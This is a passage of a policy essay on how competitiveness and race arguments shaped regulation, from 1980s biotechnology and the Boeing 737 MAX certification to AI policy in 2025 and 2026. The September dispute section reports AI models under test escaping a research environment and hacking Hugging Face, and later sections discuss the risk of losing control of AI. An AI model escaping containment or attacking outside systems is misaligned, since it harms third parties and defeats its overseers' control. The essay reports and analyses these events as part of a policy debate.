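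Reagan's White House answered with the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology of June 1986. The framework judged existing laws mostly adequate and divided the work among three agencies. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would oversee food and medicines, the Department of Agriculture would oversee plants that might become pests, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) would oversee pesticides and many microbes. The agencies would judge a product by its characteristics, regardless of whether genetic engineering had produced it. The framework aimed to protect health and the environment without impeding what it called an "infant industry".

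Critics objected that lawmakers had written these statutes for other purposes. The Department of Agriculture, for example, could regulate an engineered plant only if it might be a plant pest, a criterion that had little to do with whether the plant was safe to eat. The industry's early conduct also gave reason for concern. In 1986 the EPA fined Advanced Genetic Sciences for injecting altered bacteria into trees on its roof in Oakland before it had permission for an outdoor test.

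Even so, the framework strengthened federal oversight in one respect, by requiring private companies to get permits for many outdoor experiments. Some companies wanted regulation. The New York Times reported in 2001 that executives of Monsanto, a chemical company moving into engineered crops, had visited Vice President George Bush in late 1986 to ask for it because they thought it would reassure consumers. Fear of Japan was part of the framework's background, but the lawsuits, public distrust and the administration's general dislike of new regulation explain its contents better.

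### Quayle's council

Competitiveness was a more explicit aim in 1989, when President Bush set up a Council on Competitiveness under his vice president, Dan Quayle, to review proposed federal rules. It was separate from a private group of the same name, which business and university leaders had founded in 1986. Quayle's council could press agencies to change rules before publishing them. Democrats in Congress, led by Henry Waxman, complained that it gave companies a second hearing, in secret, after they had failed to get their way in the public rulemaking process.

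In February 1992 the White House told agencies to regulate the release of biotechnology products only where the risk was unreasonable. In May, Quayle announced a policy under which the FDA would treat most foods from engineered plants like other foods. Companies would not need approval before selling them unless, for example, the new gene added an unfamiliar substance or a possible allergen. Quayle said that the United States was "already the world leader in biotechnology" and that the administration wanted to keep it that way. Because he was defending a lead, his competitiveness argument did not rely on a narrative of decline.

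Some FDA scientists disagreed with the policy while it was being drafted, and their memos became public after critics sued the agency in 1998. Linda Kahl, an FDA compliance officer, had written that the agency was "trying to fit a square peg into a round hole" by treating genetic engineering and ordinary breeding as the same. She reported that the agency's technical experts thought the two carried different risks. A federal court upheld the policy in 2000. President Clinton had abolished Quayle's council in January 1993, but his administration kept the FDA's approach and left companies' safety consultations with the agency voluntary.

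Defenders of light regulation can point to a good safety record. In *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), a committee of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found no substantiated evidence that foods from these crops were riskier to health than other foods. The committee compared long-term trends in cancer, obesity, allergies and other conditions in North America, where people had eaten such foods since the 1990s, with trends in western Europe, where people ate much less of them, and found no pattern that pointed to harm. It did find that weeds had evolved resistance to the herbicides sprayed on engineered crops, which was a serious agricultural problem.

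Efforts to contain the crops were less successful. In 2000 campaigners found taco shells containing StarLink, an engineered corn that the EPA had approved only for animal feed, and food companies recalled hundreds of products. Government scientists tested people who reported allergic reactions and found no sign that the corn had caused them. In 2006 unapproved rice from earlier field trials turned up in the American harvest, and export markets closed to American farmers. A few months earlier, the Department of Agriculture's inspector general had reported that the department often did not know where companies were growing experimental crops.

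The health record is strong evidence that the foods were safe, but weaker evidence that the light rules were sufficient, because American consumers also benefited from checks that their government had chosen not to require. Companies voluntarily consulted the FDA about nearly all their crops, and they had to satisfy regulators in Europe and Japan before farmers could export the harvest there.

### Letting manufacturers certify aircraft

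The FAA has never had enough engineers to examine every part of an airliner. Since the 1950s it has used delegated certification, in which a manufacturer's employees carry out safety approvals on the agency's behalf. In 2005 it allowed companies to organize this work themselves, so Boeing, rather than the FAA, chose and managed the employees who acted for the government. Eventually, about 45 FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 of these Boeing employees.

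The FAA has good reasons to delegate. A company's engineers know its aircraft best, and delegation lets FAA staff concentrate on what is new or dangerous. Daniel Elwell, the FAA's acting head, told the Senate in 2019 that doing all the work itself would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. American air travel had also become very safe under the system, with no passenger deaths in accidents on U.S. airlines from February 2009 until April 2018.

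Manufacturers thought that the FAA still delegated too little and took too long, and they argued for change by pointing to exports and jobs. In the FAA Modernization and Reform Act of 2012, Congress ordered the agency to review its certification process with industry and make it more efficient. The FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018 required the agency to let a company carry out all the functions covered by its FAA-approved procedures, unless the agency found a safety or public-interest reason to limit them. Supporters argued that quicker approvals would help American manufacturers compete abroad. The New York Times reported in 2019 that Boeing had lobbied for the change.

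President Trump signed the 2018 law on 5 October. On 29 October a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 another 737 MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157.

Boeing had fitted the MAX with larger engines, which tended to push its nose up in some steep maneuvers. The company added software called MCAS that could push the nose down by moving the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor, although the aircraft had two, and on both flights a false reading made it push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had made the software much more powerful during development, and the FAA engineers who reviewed the plane did not fully understand the change. The company left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

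After the first 737 MAX crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency warned pilots and let the planes keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash, and the United States followed two days later.

### What caused the failure

After an 18-month investigation, Democratic staff of the House transportation committee published *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which blamed the aircraft's two crashes on Boeing's faulty assumptions and secrecy and on "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". In one simulator test, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS and had judged the result catastrophic, but Boeing did not tell the FAA. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 percent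 of the responding employees who acted for the FAA reported undue pressure.

In an earlier report, from January 2020, an expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary judged the system much more favorably. It concluded that delegation was effective and that the FAA should improve it, and it did not think that a longer review of the MAX as an entirely new aircraft would have made it safer. Some of the worst concealment also involved work that the FAA had not delegated. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided how much training airlines must give, which did that work itself. Prosecutors charged only one of the two pilots, and a jury acquitted him.

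The dates limit how much one can blame on the two laws. The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017, so the 2018 act cannot have weakened that review. The 2012 act encouraged delegation, but the system that gave Boeing control over the FAA's representatives dated from 2005. The House staff's evidence supports the narrower conclusion that Congress kept pushing for more delegation while the system was already failing at Boeing.

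### A company's rival and a nation's

The pressure on the MAX program came from Airbus. In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, which used much less fuel than existing models. The following July American Airlines, long a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 Airbus jets along with 200 from Boeing. Boeing had been considering a new plane, but it launched the MAX within weeks because an updated 737 would be ready sooner. It also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training to switch to the MAX. Fear of losing customers could explain each of these decisions, whatever Boeing's managers thought about American decline.

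National arguments mattered at a different stage, when lawmakers decided how much authority to give manufacturers. Boeing could gain sales by saving a few months, but the United States also had an interest in foreign governments' trust in FAA certificates, which let American aircraft enter service abroad without a full second examination. After the crashes, European and Canadian regulators reviewed the MAX themselves. Airbus delivered 863 aircraft in 2019, according to *Perfidious Albion?*, while Boeing delivered 380. The weak certification check therefore hurt American exports far more than a slower one would have.

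Rivalry and delegation were not enough on their own to cause such a failure. Airbus faced the same competition, and European regulators also let approved manufacturers do much of their own certification work, yet the A320neo had no comparable accidents. The difference may be due to the older 737 design, Boeing's management or partly luck, but nobody can be sure with only two manufacturers to compare.

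The loss of national standing then became an argument for stricter oversight. Members of both parties complained that the FAA was no longer the world's "gold standard", and in December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act required the FAA to approve each company employee who acted on its behalf, and to examine the assumptions behind critical new design features before delegating decisions about them. It also required companies to disclose safety-critical information and set penalties for managers who interfered with the FAA's representatives.

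Some of the stricter oversight was later relaxed. The 2020 law required modern cockpit alerts on any airliner certified after December 2022. Boeing's chief executive warned that the company might cancel its largest MAX model, and Congress exempted two models still awaiting approval in return for safety improvements across the fleet. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the law found that Boeing employees who acted for the FAA could still face retaliation through decisions such as pay. In September 2025, the FAA again began letting Boeing issue final safety certificates for some new MAX jets, which the agency had stopped in 2019.

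### Krugman against competitiveness

People who make such arguments assume that countries compete much as companies do. The economist Paul Krugman attacked that assumption in *Competitiveness: A Dangerous Obsession* (*Foreign Affairs*, 1994), calling competitiveness "a meaningless word when applied to national economies". A company that cannot sell its products goes out of business, but a country does not. Coca-Cola gains little when Pepsi does well, whereas Americans can gain from a richer Japan, which buys their exports and sells them better goods.

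Krugman also checked whether foreign competition had held back American living standards. He compared output per hour with the purchasing power of that output, which falls when a country has to sell its exports more cheaply. From 1959 to 1973 output per hour grew by 1.85 percent a year and its purchasing power by 1.87 percent. From 1973 to 1990 the figures were 0.73 and 0.65 percent. Slower productivity growth at home therefore explained about 91 percent of the slowdown in purchasing power, and foreign competition could explain very little. He warned that politicians who believed otherwise would waste money on favored industries, start trade wars and make poor decisions even in areas unrelated to trade.

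Several critics replied in the magazine's next issue. Clyde Prestowitz, a former trade negotiator, argued that countries do compete directly in industries such as aircraft, where one country's manufacturer wins orders at the expense of another's. The economist Lester Thurow argued that industries with high wages and fast-growing productivity matter more than their share of the economy suggests, and that foreign competitors push domestic companies to improve. Stephen Cohen defended a 1985 presidential commission's definition, under which a country is competitive if it can sell in open world markets while its citizens' real incomes rise. Krugman answered that this definition was an awkward way of describing productivity.

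Prestowitz's example was strong, and Krugman had helped develop the theory behind it. In a 1987 article, Krugman imagined a new airliner with room for only one producer. If Boeing and Airbus both build it, each loses 5. If only one builds it, that company earns 100. Boeing is ready first, so without a subsidy Airbus would stay out. If Europe gives Airbus a subsidy of 10 to build the airliner, Airbus earns at least 5 whatever Boeing does. Boeing then expects a loss and withdraws, and Airbus earns 110, a net gain for Europe of 100 after the subsidy.

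The result depends on estimating the payoffs correctly. If Boeing could earn even 5 with both planes on the market, it would stay, Airbus would lose 5 before the subsidy, and Europe would be 5 worse off. Governments rarely have such figures in advance. The British and French cabinets paid for Concorde hoping to capture a market for a few hundred aircraft, but that market never existed.

A quicker safety approval can act like the subsidy in this example, since a manufacturer approved sooner may win orders from a slower rival. Krugman's critics are right that national gains are possible in such an industry, and a regulator who delays a sound aircraft for no reason does harm. But if approval is quicker because it is less thorough, passengers bear some of the risk, and a crash can destroy the sales that the speed was meant to win. Krugman's calculation applies to most other industries. A rule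 that wastes resources lowers living standards by making work at home less productive, even if the country has no foreign rivals.

Krugman admitted that calling a sensible policy "competitive" could win it more support, and that he had done so himself. He thought this was a bad habit, because people who accept the competitiveness argument for education or research will also accept it for harmful policies.

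## AI policy in 2025 and 2026: what governments said and what they changed

Since January 2025, American officials have justified both looser and tighter AI rules by arguing that the United States must stay ahead of China. European and British leaders have worried about falling behind both countries. China's leaders describe AI as a field of great-power competition but enforce binding rules on it. Speeches and legal changes have public dates, so readers can compare what each government said with how it changed its own oversight.

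### Washington removes checks

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the developers of the most powerful AI models to share their safety test results with the government. Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and three days later signed another, titled "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". The White House called Biden's requirements "onerous" and, as Abiri notes, presented them as a threat to the country's technological leadership.

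On 11 February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". He also warned allies against working with authoritarian regimes on AI. That winter, a cost-cutting team led by Elon Musk targeted federal employees on probation for dismissal. According to Rendall and colleagues, these employees included most of the government's AI staff, some of whom worked on safety. The cuts were part of a general reduction in staff and did not depend on any argument about China.

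The AI Action Plan followed on 23 July 2025, and Trump signed three executive orders with it. Arnold & Porter's *America’s AI Action Plan* (2025) lists their subjects as "woke AI" in government, permits for data centers and exports of American AI. The plan told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when deciding whether to give it AI-related funds. But it also called for government testing of frontier models for national security risks and for research on how to understand and control AI systems. The plan objected much more to checks that could delay a product than to testing itself.

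Congress has passed no general AI law, so most binding American rules come from the states. In May 2025 the House approved a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a large tax and spending bill. Supporters warned that without the ban the country would lose to China. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said that month that the way to win was to innovate faster, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". On 1 July the Senate, including Cruz, voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

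Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. He signed an executive order on 11 December 2025, six days after his administration complained of Europe's "regulatory suffocation" in its National Security Strategy. The order created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. The department has since joined a lawsuit by Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). But a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, and states have kept legislating. California and New York have passed laws on frontier models. In May 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, endorsed a similar bill in Illinois that would require safety reports, according to Axios' *3 big conflicts in race against China* (2026).

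David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, defended the December order at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. Bove (2026), in *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*, reports that Sacks feared a "fit of pessimism" and thought that 1,200 different state laws could make the country lose the race. Sacks cited a survey in which 83 percent of people in China saw AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with 39 percent of Americans. He came closer to a decline narrative than the AI Action Plan had, because he described pessimism as a Western condition, much as Wiener had described Britain losing its taste for industry. But the policy he wanted was close to what the House had approved eight months earlier.

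### Claude Mythos and the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company gave it only to selected organizations. By mid-May, according to Axios, disagreements among officials and Trump's trip to China were delaying the government's response. A bipartisan group of 32 House members wrote to the White House demanding faster action.

Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he did not like "certain aspects" of it. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from technology executives and from Sacks, who had left his post by then (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). The worry was that the order could hinder American competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026).

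Trump signed a narrower version of the order on 2 June. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to design classified tests of models' hacking abilities and to decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before release, but they would not need a license. Although the order created this new check, its opening lines, published in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), credit American leadership partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

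Lawyers disagreed about how new the arrangement was. Ropes & Gray (2026) called it the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before release. But Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* points out that companies had already been submitting models to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The main changes were the fixed review period and the role of an intelligence agency. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned that classification could limit transparency and let the government widen or narrow its reviews without telling the public.

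Ten days later, on 12 June, the government went much further than the order allowed for. The Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that forced Anthropic to take its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline worldwide, though the restriction on Fable 5 was temporary. Officials also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners. In a letter, five Democratic senators asked what standard officials had applied, what legal authority they had, and how a company could appeal (Gioino 2026, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*).

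Securitization theory, which describes how leaders use existential threats to escape ordinary procedures, fits this episode well. Officials acted without a hearing or a published rule, but they used their exceptional powers to restrain a technology rather than free it. The government ended the summer with more power over frontier models, and outsiders had little way to judge how well it used that power. On 3 August officials announced that they had finished the voluntary framework required by the June order, but they did not disclose its contents.

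### The September dispute

In July, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026). In September a researcher resigned from Anthropic, saying the company was not doing enough to prevent mass destruction, and AI executives began to discuss slowing down together.

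*Will regulating AI let China get ahead* (Phillips, 2026) describes how politicians responded. Trump called the worst fears a "hoax" and said the country would be in "a very bad position" if it did not win. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to pause development until Congress had created an oversight agency. Cruz said he would rather have "American killer robots and not Chinese killer robots", but was also working on a bipartisan bill about catastrophic biological and nuclear risks.

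Congress considered several proposals to trade state oversight of AI for federal oversight. In June, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft that would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In return, four leading developers would undergo audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A draft by Senate negotiators went further, giving AI companies a legal duty of care and letting the government block unsafe models, while also overriding state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 14 September 2026). On 7 October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, published her own principles, which included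 a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). Lawmakers were still exchanging drafts and had not agreed on a bill.

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord. Each company promised to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor and have a board committee review the auditor's reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump planned a board of about ten people to oversee the accord. He called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it (Hürriyet Daily News, *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge*). The text leaves open the possibility of turning the promises into law.

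In May Trump's treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the United States and China would set up a protocol on AI safety, and that this was possible only because the United States was ahead. After meeting President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this commitment.

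### Europe postpones its own rules

Draghi published his report on European competitiveness in September 2024, a month after the EU's AI Act became law. The act's broadest duties concern "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants or helps run a power grid. Developers of these systems must manage risks, keep records and make human supervision possible. The duties were due to apply from August 2026. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU technology laws that would postpone the high-risk duties until December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

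In May 2026 the European Parliament agreed to weaken and delay EU AI rules, according to Axios. The Commission had already withdrawn a proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. But the Commission did not propose postponing the duties for general-purpose models, which took effect in August 2025 and require companies that build the most capable models to assess them for serious risks and report serious incidents. Europe therefore loosened its checks on how people use AI much more than its checks on frontier AI. EU officials have legal powers over frontier AI that Congress has not given to any American agency.

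### Britain turns to growth, then to control

Britain's Labour government came to power in July 2024 promising binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models. In January 2025 it published a plan to raise economic growth through AI. In February it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and, like the United States, refused to sign the declaration at the Paris summit. Ministers postponed the promised bill, though the institute kept testing models. Abiri attributes the delay to a worry that overly prescriptive rules might scare off investment, a concern he accepts was legitimate.

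In the summer of 2026, after Washington restricted foreign access to Fable 5, the British government grew worried about depending on other countries and began to assess how losing American models would affect the economy and security, according to Kahn. It was already putting £1.1 billion into AI hardware and £500 million into a fund for national AI capabilities. This fear of weakness led to spending but did not change safety rules.

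On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to win support for a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks. The call has not yet produced a law. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham had indicated international principles should come before a British AI bill.

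### China competes and regulates

Xi told the Communist Party's leaders in 2018 that China must occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies. In April 2025 he called AI "a strategic technology" and urged officials to master advanced chips, but also warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges". Gao Wen, a leading computer scientist, described AI in the party's newspaper as the "strategic commanding height for competition among major powers". Abiri concludes that party leaders treat AI as a contest for national survival. The remarks he quotes are better evidence that they see a contest than that they see national survival at stake, and they include no warning that China is declining.

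China's rules are binding. Under the 2023 rules on generative AI, regulators held back Baidu's chatbot for about six months while they completed its security assessment. They later worked faster, and 346 services had registered by March 2025. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. Kahn points out that these labeling rules are stricter than American ones.

Scholars disagree about how strict China's AI regulation is overall. Abiri cites the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the 2023 rules "quite heavy-handed", and the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang, who thinks that China's lenience may give its companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. Both could be right, because regulators are strict about what chatbots may say and more flexible about how companies develop them. A security assessment that checks for "core socialist values"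 reveals little about whether a model could help someone make a weapon. China's example shows that a government can regulate AI while racing to develop it, but it is weaker evidence that a country can keep up in that race under the kind of strict safety rules that Western advocates want.

### Abiri's tests

Abiri accepts that nations compete over AI but argues that dropping safety rules helps them win only if an early lead lasts, rules slow developers substantially, and getting ahead adds more security than the lack of rules takes away. He thinks all three assumptions are false.

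Abiri cites the shrinking gap between American and Chinese models as evidence against a lasting lead. On a popular ranking in which users compare chatbots, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. In 2024 private investors put about $109 billion into AI in the United States and $9.3 billion in China, and the United States had about ten times as much computing power. He attributes the convergence to falling costs, published research, openly released models and the movement of researchers between companies and countries.

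Later estimates of the gap vary, partly because they measure different things. In May 2026 a Commerce Department analysis put a leading Chinese model about eight months behind the American frontier. In December the researcher Sebastian Raschka put the best Chinese open model about three months behind the best American products that anyone can buy. It is hard to call such a short lead lasting. But people who expect AI to speed up its own development think a few months could be decisive at the right moment, and past convergence is not enough to determine whether they are right.

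Abiri's evidence that rules don't have to slow developers comes mostly from other industries. Britain's financial regulator let companies test new products under supervision, and those in the scheme raised about 15 percent more money. In the United States, the median time to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress let the Food and Drug Administration charge companies fees to pay for reviewers. He also cites Anu Bradford, a law professor who attributes Europe's weakness in technology mainly to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and restrictive immigration policy. He concedes that bad rules are costly, and says an American banking law of 2010 raised the industry's costs by more than $50 billion a year.

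The drug example shows that money and deadlines make reviews faster, but faster reviews still take time. If the American lead is eight months, a 9.9-month review would use up all of it, Baidu's six-month wait would use up three-quarters, and the 30 days in Trump's June order would use up about an eighth. Abiri's finding that leads are short weakens the case for giving up safety rules, but it also makes a slow safety review a bigger concern for anyone who values the lead. These two effects are easiest to reconcile when reviews are short and companies can prepare for them while still training a model.

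To judge whether getting ahead improves security, he considers near-term hacking and disinformation, then biological weapons, and finally AI that nobody can control. In each case he expects a country that races without safeguards to create dangers that soon spread to its rivals and back. The events of 2026 partly support him. Within weeks of the dispute over Fable 5, Swanson (2026), in *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment*, wrote that cheap Chinese models might nearly match Fable 5's hacking abilities. But American rules would not bind the Chinese companies that release those models, so caution in the United States mostly slows the United States unless those companies depend heavily on copying American work, in which case it slows everyone.

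The position Abiri criticizes is also rather extreme. Few officials argue for abolishing all safety oversight, and many who invoke China want one federal rule in place of fifty state ones. His tests are more useful when applied to particular rules, to ask how much delay each one causes and how much danger it removes.

### Dangers of racing

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung object to the AI race itself. They assume that AI may soon match people at most intellectual work and then quickly surpass them. Their first objection is that at most one country can win, and it might not be the United States. If China is not yet racing, American talk of a race may persuade it to start.

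They also fear war. Officials can count missiles but not AI capabilities, so each of two rival governments could believe it was stronger. Shorter decision times could tempt some states to automate the launch of nuclear weapons. A government that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage might attack first. Rendall and colleagues doubt that leaders would start a war over a technology many of them regard as science fiction, but they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

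They worry most that people could lose control of AI altogether. Like Armstrong and colleagues, they expect a race to reward whoever skips precautions. A race also encourages secrecy, which makes public debate about the dangers harder. They quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang that officials might accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" if lagging behind seemed unacceptable. A minister who counts lost national standing as a harm of delay makes the same calculation.

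Some people who share this concern want to race anyway. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that a "healthy lead" would let the United States slow down at the critical moment to spend time on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that this would work only if China did not attack in the meantime and the American government were willing to give up part of its lead. They see little sign of that willingness in the Trump administration. The directive of 12 June, which stopped the release of a leading model, is some evidence against their view. But officials acted because they feared hacking, and three months later Trump was dismissing fears of extinction.

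It is uncertain whether China is racing. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the strict technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they point out that Washington has allowed Nvidia to sell some advanced chips to China. But Swanson writes that Xi has "ordered full-speed ahead". Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Gioino there were early signs that Chinese officials were debating whether to keep foreigners from using the country's most advanced models. Such a restriction would be the kind of evidence that Rendall and colleagues did not find.

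### The case for acceleration

In August 2026 Sacks objected to proposals for a federal AI regulator, which he called "a DMV for AI" after the state offices where Americans wait in line for driving licenses. He predicted that models would queue for approval and that the United States would handicap itself against China, which "will not adopt the same constraints". He also accused Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules so costly that only the largest companies could follow them. Amodei replied that Anthropic favored rules exempting smaller companies and less capable models.

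Swanson, of the conservative think tank the Heritage Foundation, made a broader argument in July. He wrote that light regulation let American companies invest $3 trillion in the internet between 1995 and 2025, and that they plan to invest more than $6 trillion in AI over the next five years. He thinks competition regulates companies better than officials do, because customers can leave a provider that treats them badly. He also argues that good AI is the best defense against bad AI. Advanced models have found and helped fix thousands of software flaws, and Hugging Face used a Chinese open model to repel the attack by OpenAI's AI.

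The last example is a good one because Hugging Face might have been worse off if only a few approved companies had access to strong models. Competition is a less convincing safeguard against accidents that hurt people who are not customers. Nobody at Hugging Face had chosen to take part in OpenAI's test. The fear of regulatory capture is reasonable, but Congress can reduce the danger by exempting small developers. Kahn adds that San Francisco inspects its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them, and that the United States won the Cold War while strictly regulating nuclear material. The nuclear comparison is more relevant because restaurants do not compete with foreign powers.

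### What moved the rules

| Change | Likeliest main cause | Part played by talk of decline or a race |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal of Biden's order, January 2025 | Trump's election | Justified a promise he had already made |
| Ban on state AI laws, May to July 2025 | Lobbying and dislike of regulation | Helped in the House, failed in the Senate |
| Delay of the EU's high-risk rules | Late technical standards and business lobbying | Probably made a long delay easier to propose |
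| Delay of Britain's AI bill | Desire for investment | Small |
| Narrowing of Trump's order, May 2026 | Reported calls from Sacks and executives | Competitiveness was the reported objection |
| Directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Fear of hacking | None that is visible |
| Voluntary accord, September 2026 | Incidents and public fear | Trump continued the race talk while signing |

The Republican Party had promised to repeal Biden's order in its July 2024 platform. On 27 January 2025, a week after the repeal, Sacks posted that the success of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 proved Trump right, because Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies". DeepSeek's success could not have motivated the promise, which the party had made six months earlier.

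The ban on state laws had a similar history. Two months before the House vote, OpenAI and Google had asked for federal rules that would override state ones. Senators heard the warning about China but still rejected the ban almost unanimously, because some of the state laws protected children and musicians in their own states. The race narrative seems to have limited influence on politicians who can name the people a rule protects.

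Europe is the most likely place for talk of decline to have changed AI policy. In 2024 Draghi blamed over-regulation for Europe's weakness, and in September 2025 he urged the EU to pause the high-risk stage of the AI Act. Two months later the Commission proposed delaying it. But more than forty European executives had already asked for a two-year pause in July, and the Commission said it proposed the delay because the technical standards companies needed were late. Late standards alone would explain a short delay, though Draghi's warnings help to explain why governments that had recently been proud of the act accepted a delay of more than a year.

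The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, attributes Europe's shift to gains by right-wing parties, the treatment of AI as a security matter, and pressure from Trump. American pressure was real, but the timing limits how much of the shift it can explain. On the day Vance spoke in Paris, the Commission announced the withdrawal of the liability directive, saying it foresaw no agreement on the text. Its proposal to delay the AI Act came 16 days before the White House warned of "civilizational erasure".

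The clearest case of a competitiveness argument weakening oversight is the order that Trump did not sign on 21 May 2026. People with an interest in the industry reportedly objected to the broader version that was ready, and he signed a narrower one 12 days later. Because they were also lobbying, we cannot tell whether their argument or their influence changed his mind. The argument was not about decline, since the United States was ahead.

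The American moves toward more oversight in 2026 followed demonstrations of what the models could do. The June order and the directive came after Mythos, and the accord came after the attack on Hugging Face. Midterm elections were also approaching, and voters in many places opposed new data centers. Talk about China barely changed. Cruz warned about losing to China in May 2025, when he wanted to block state rules, and again in September 2026, when he was working on a bill against catastrophic risks.

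Fear of losing to China was also used to argue for better rules. In their August letter, the Democratic senators argued that unpredictable orders like the one against Fable 5 would drive customers to Chinese models, and they asked for consistent standards. Bresnick agreed that unpredictability was making things worse, but thought companies chose Chinese models mainly because they were cheaper and easier to adapt. Swanson, also concerned about China, objected to the same order but concluded that Washington should regulate less.

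## AI companies: what their documents and staff show about culture

A handful of companies decide day to day how carefully their staff build frontier AI. Outsiders can learn about these companies' attitudes from what their leaders write, the safety rules they publish, and what their employees sign, post or resign over. Some of these records deserve more trust than others. A leader risks almost nothing by writing about the survival of the West, but a company can be embarrassed if it breaks a rule it has published, and a researcher who resigns usually gives up a large salary.

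### What leaders write

The investor Marc Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023. He argues that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology, and that it must come from technology because rich societies are having fewer children and resources are limited. He says a society that stops growing turns to infighting and eventually collapses. He blames a sixty-year "mass demoralization campaign" against technology, and *‘Change the World’ idealism is dying in Silicon Valley* (Weber, 2026) notes that the manifesto lists "tech ethics" and "trust and safety" among the enemy's ideas. This decline narrative is close to the argument that caution causes stagnation, and it hardly depends on a foreign rival. Andreessen had made the race argument in a separate essay that June, which called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI.

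Andreessen also wrote that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder", according to The New Republic's *How the Tech World Turned Evil*, a hostile account of the industry. By that reasoning, deaths that a skipped safety check would have prevented should count too. He could reply that AI will save far more people than it harms, but testing that estimate would take "risk management", which is among the ideas he attacks.

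Alex Karp, the chief executive of the software company Palantir, and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska published *The Technological Republic* in February 2025. They argue that Silicon Valley grew out of a partnership with the American military and then wasted its talent on advertising, shopping and photo-sharing apps. They blame an educated elite that no longer dares to say what the nation is for. They warn that rivals will build AI weapons while Americans debate whether to. The book is aimed more at engineers who refuse military work than at regulators. Palantir sells software to armed forces, so their remedy would also enlarge its market.

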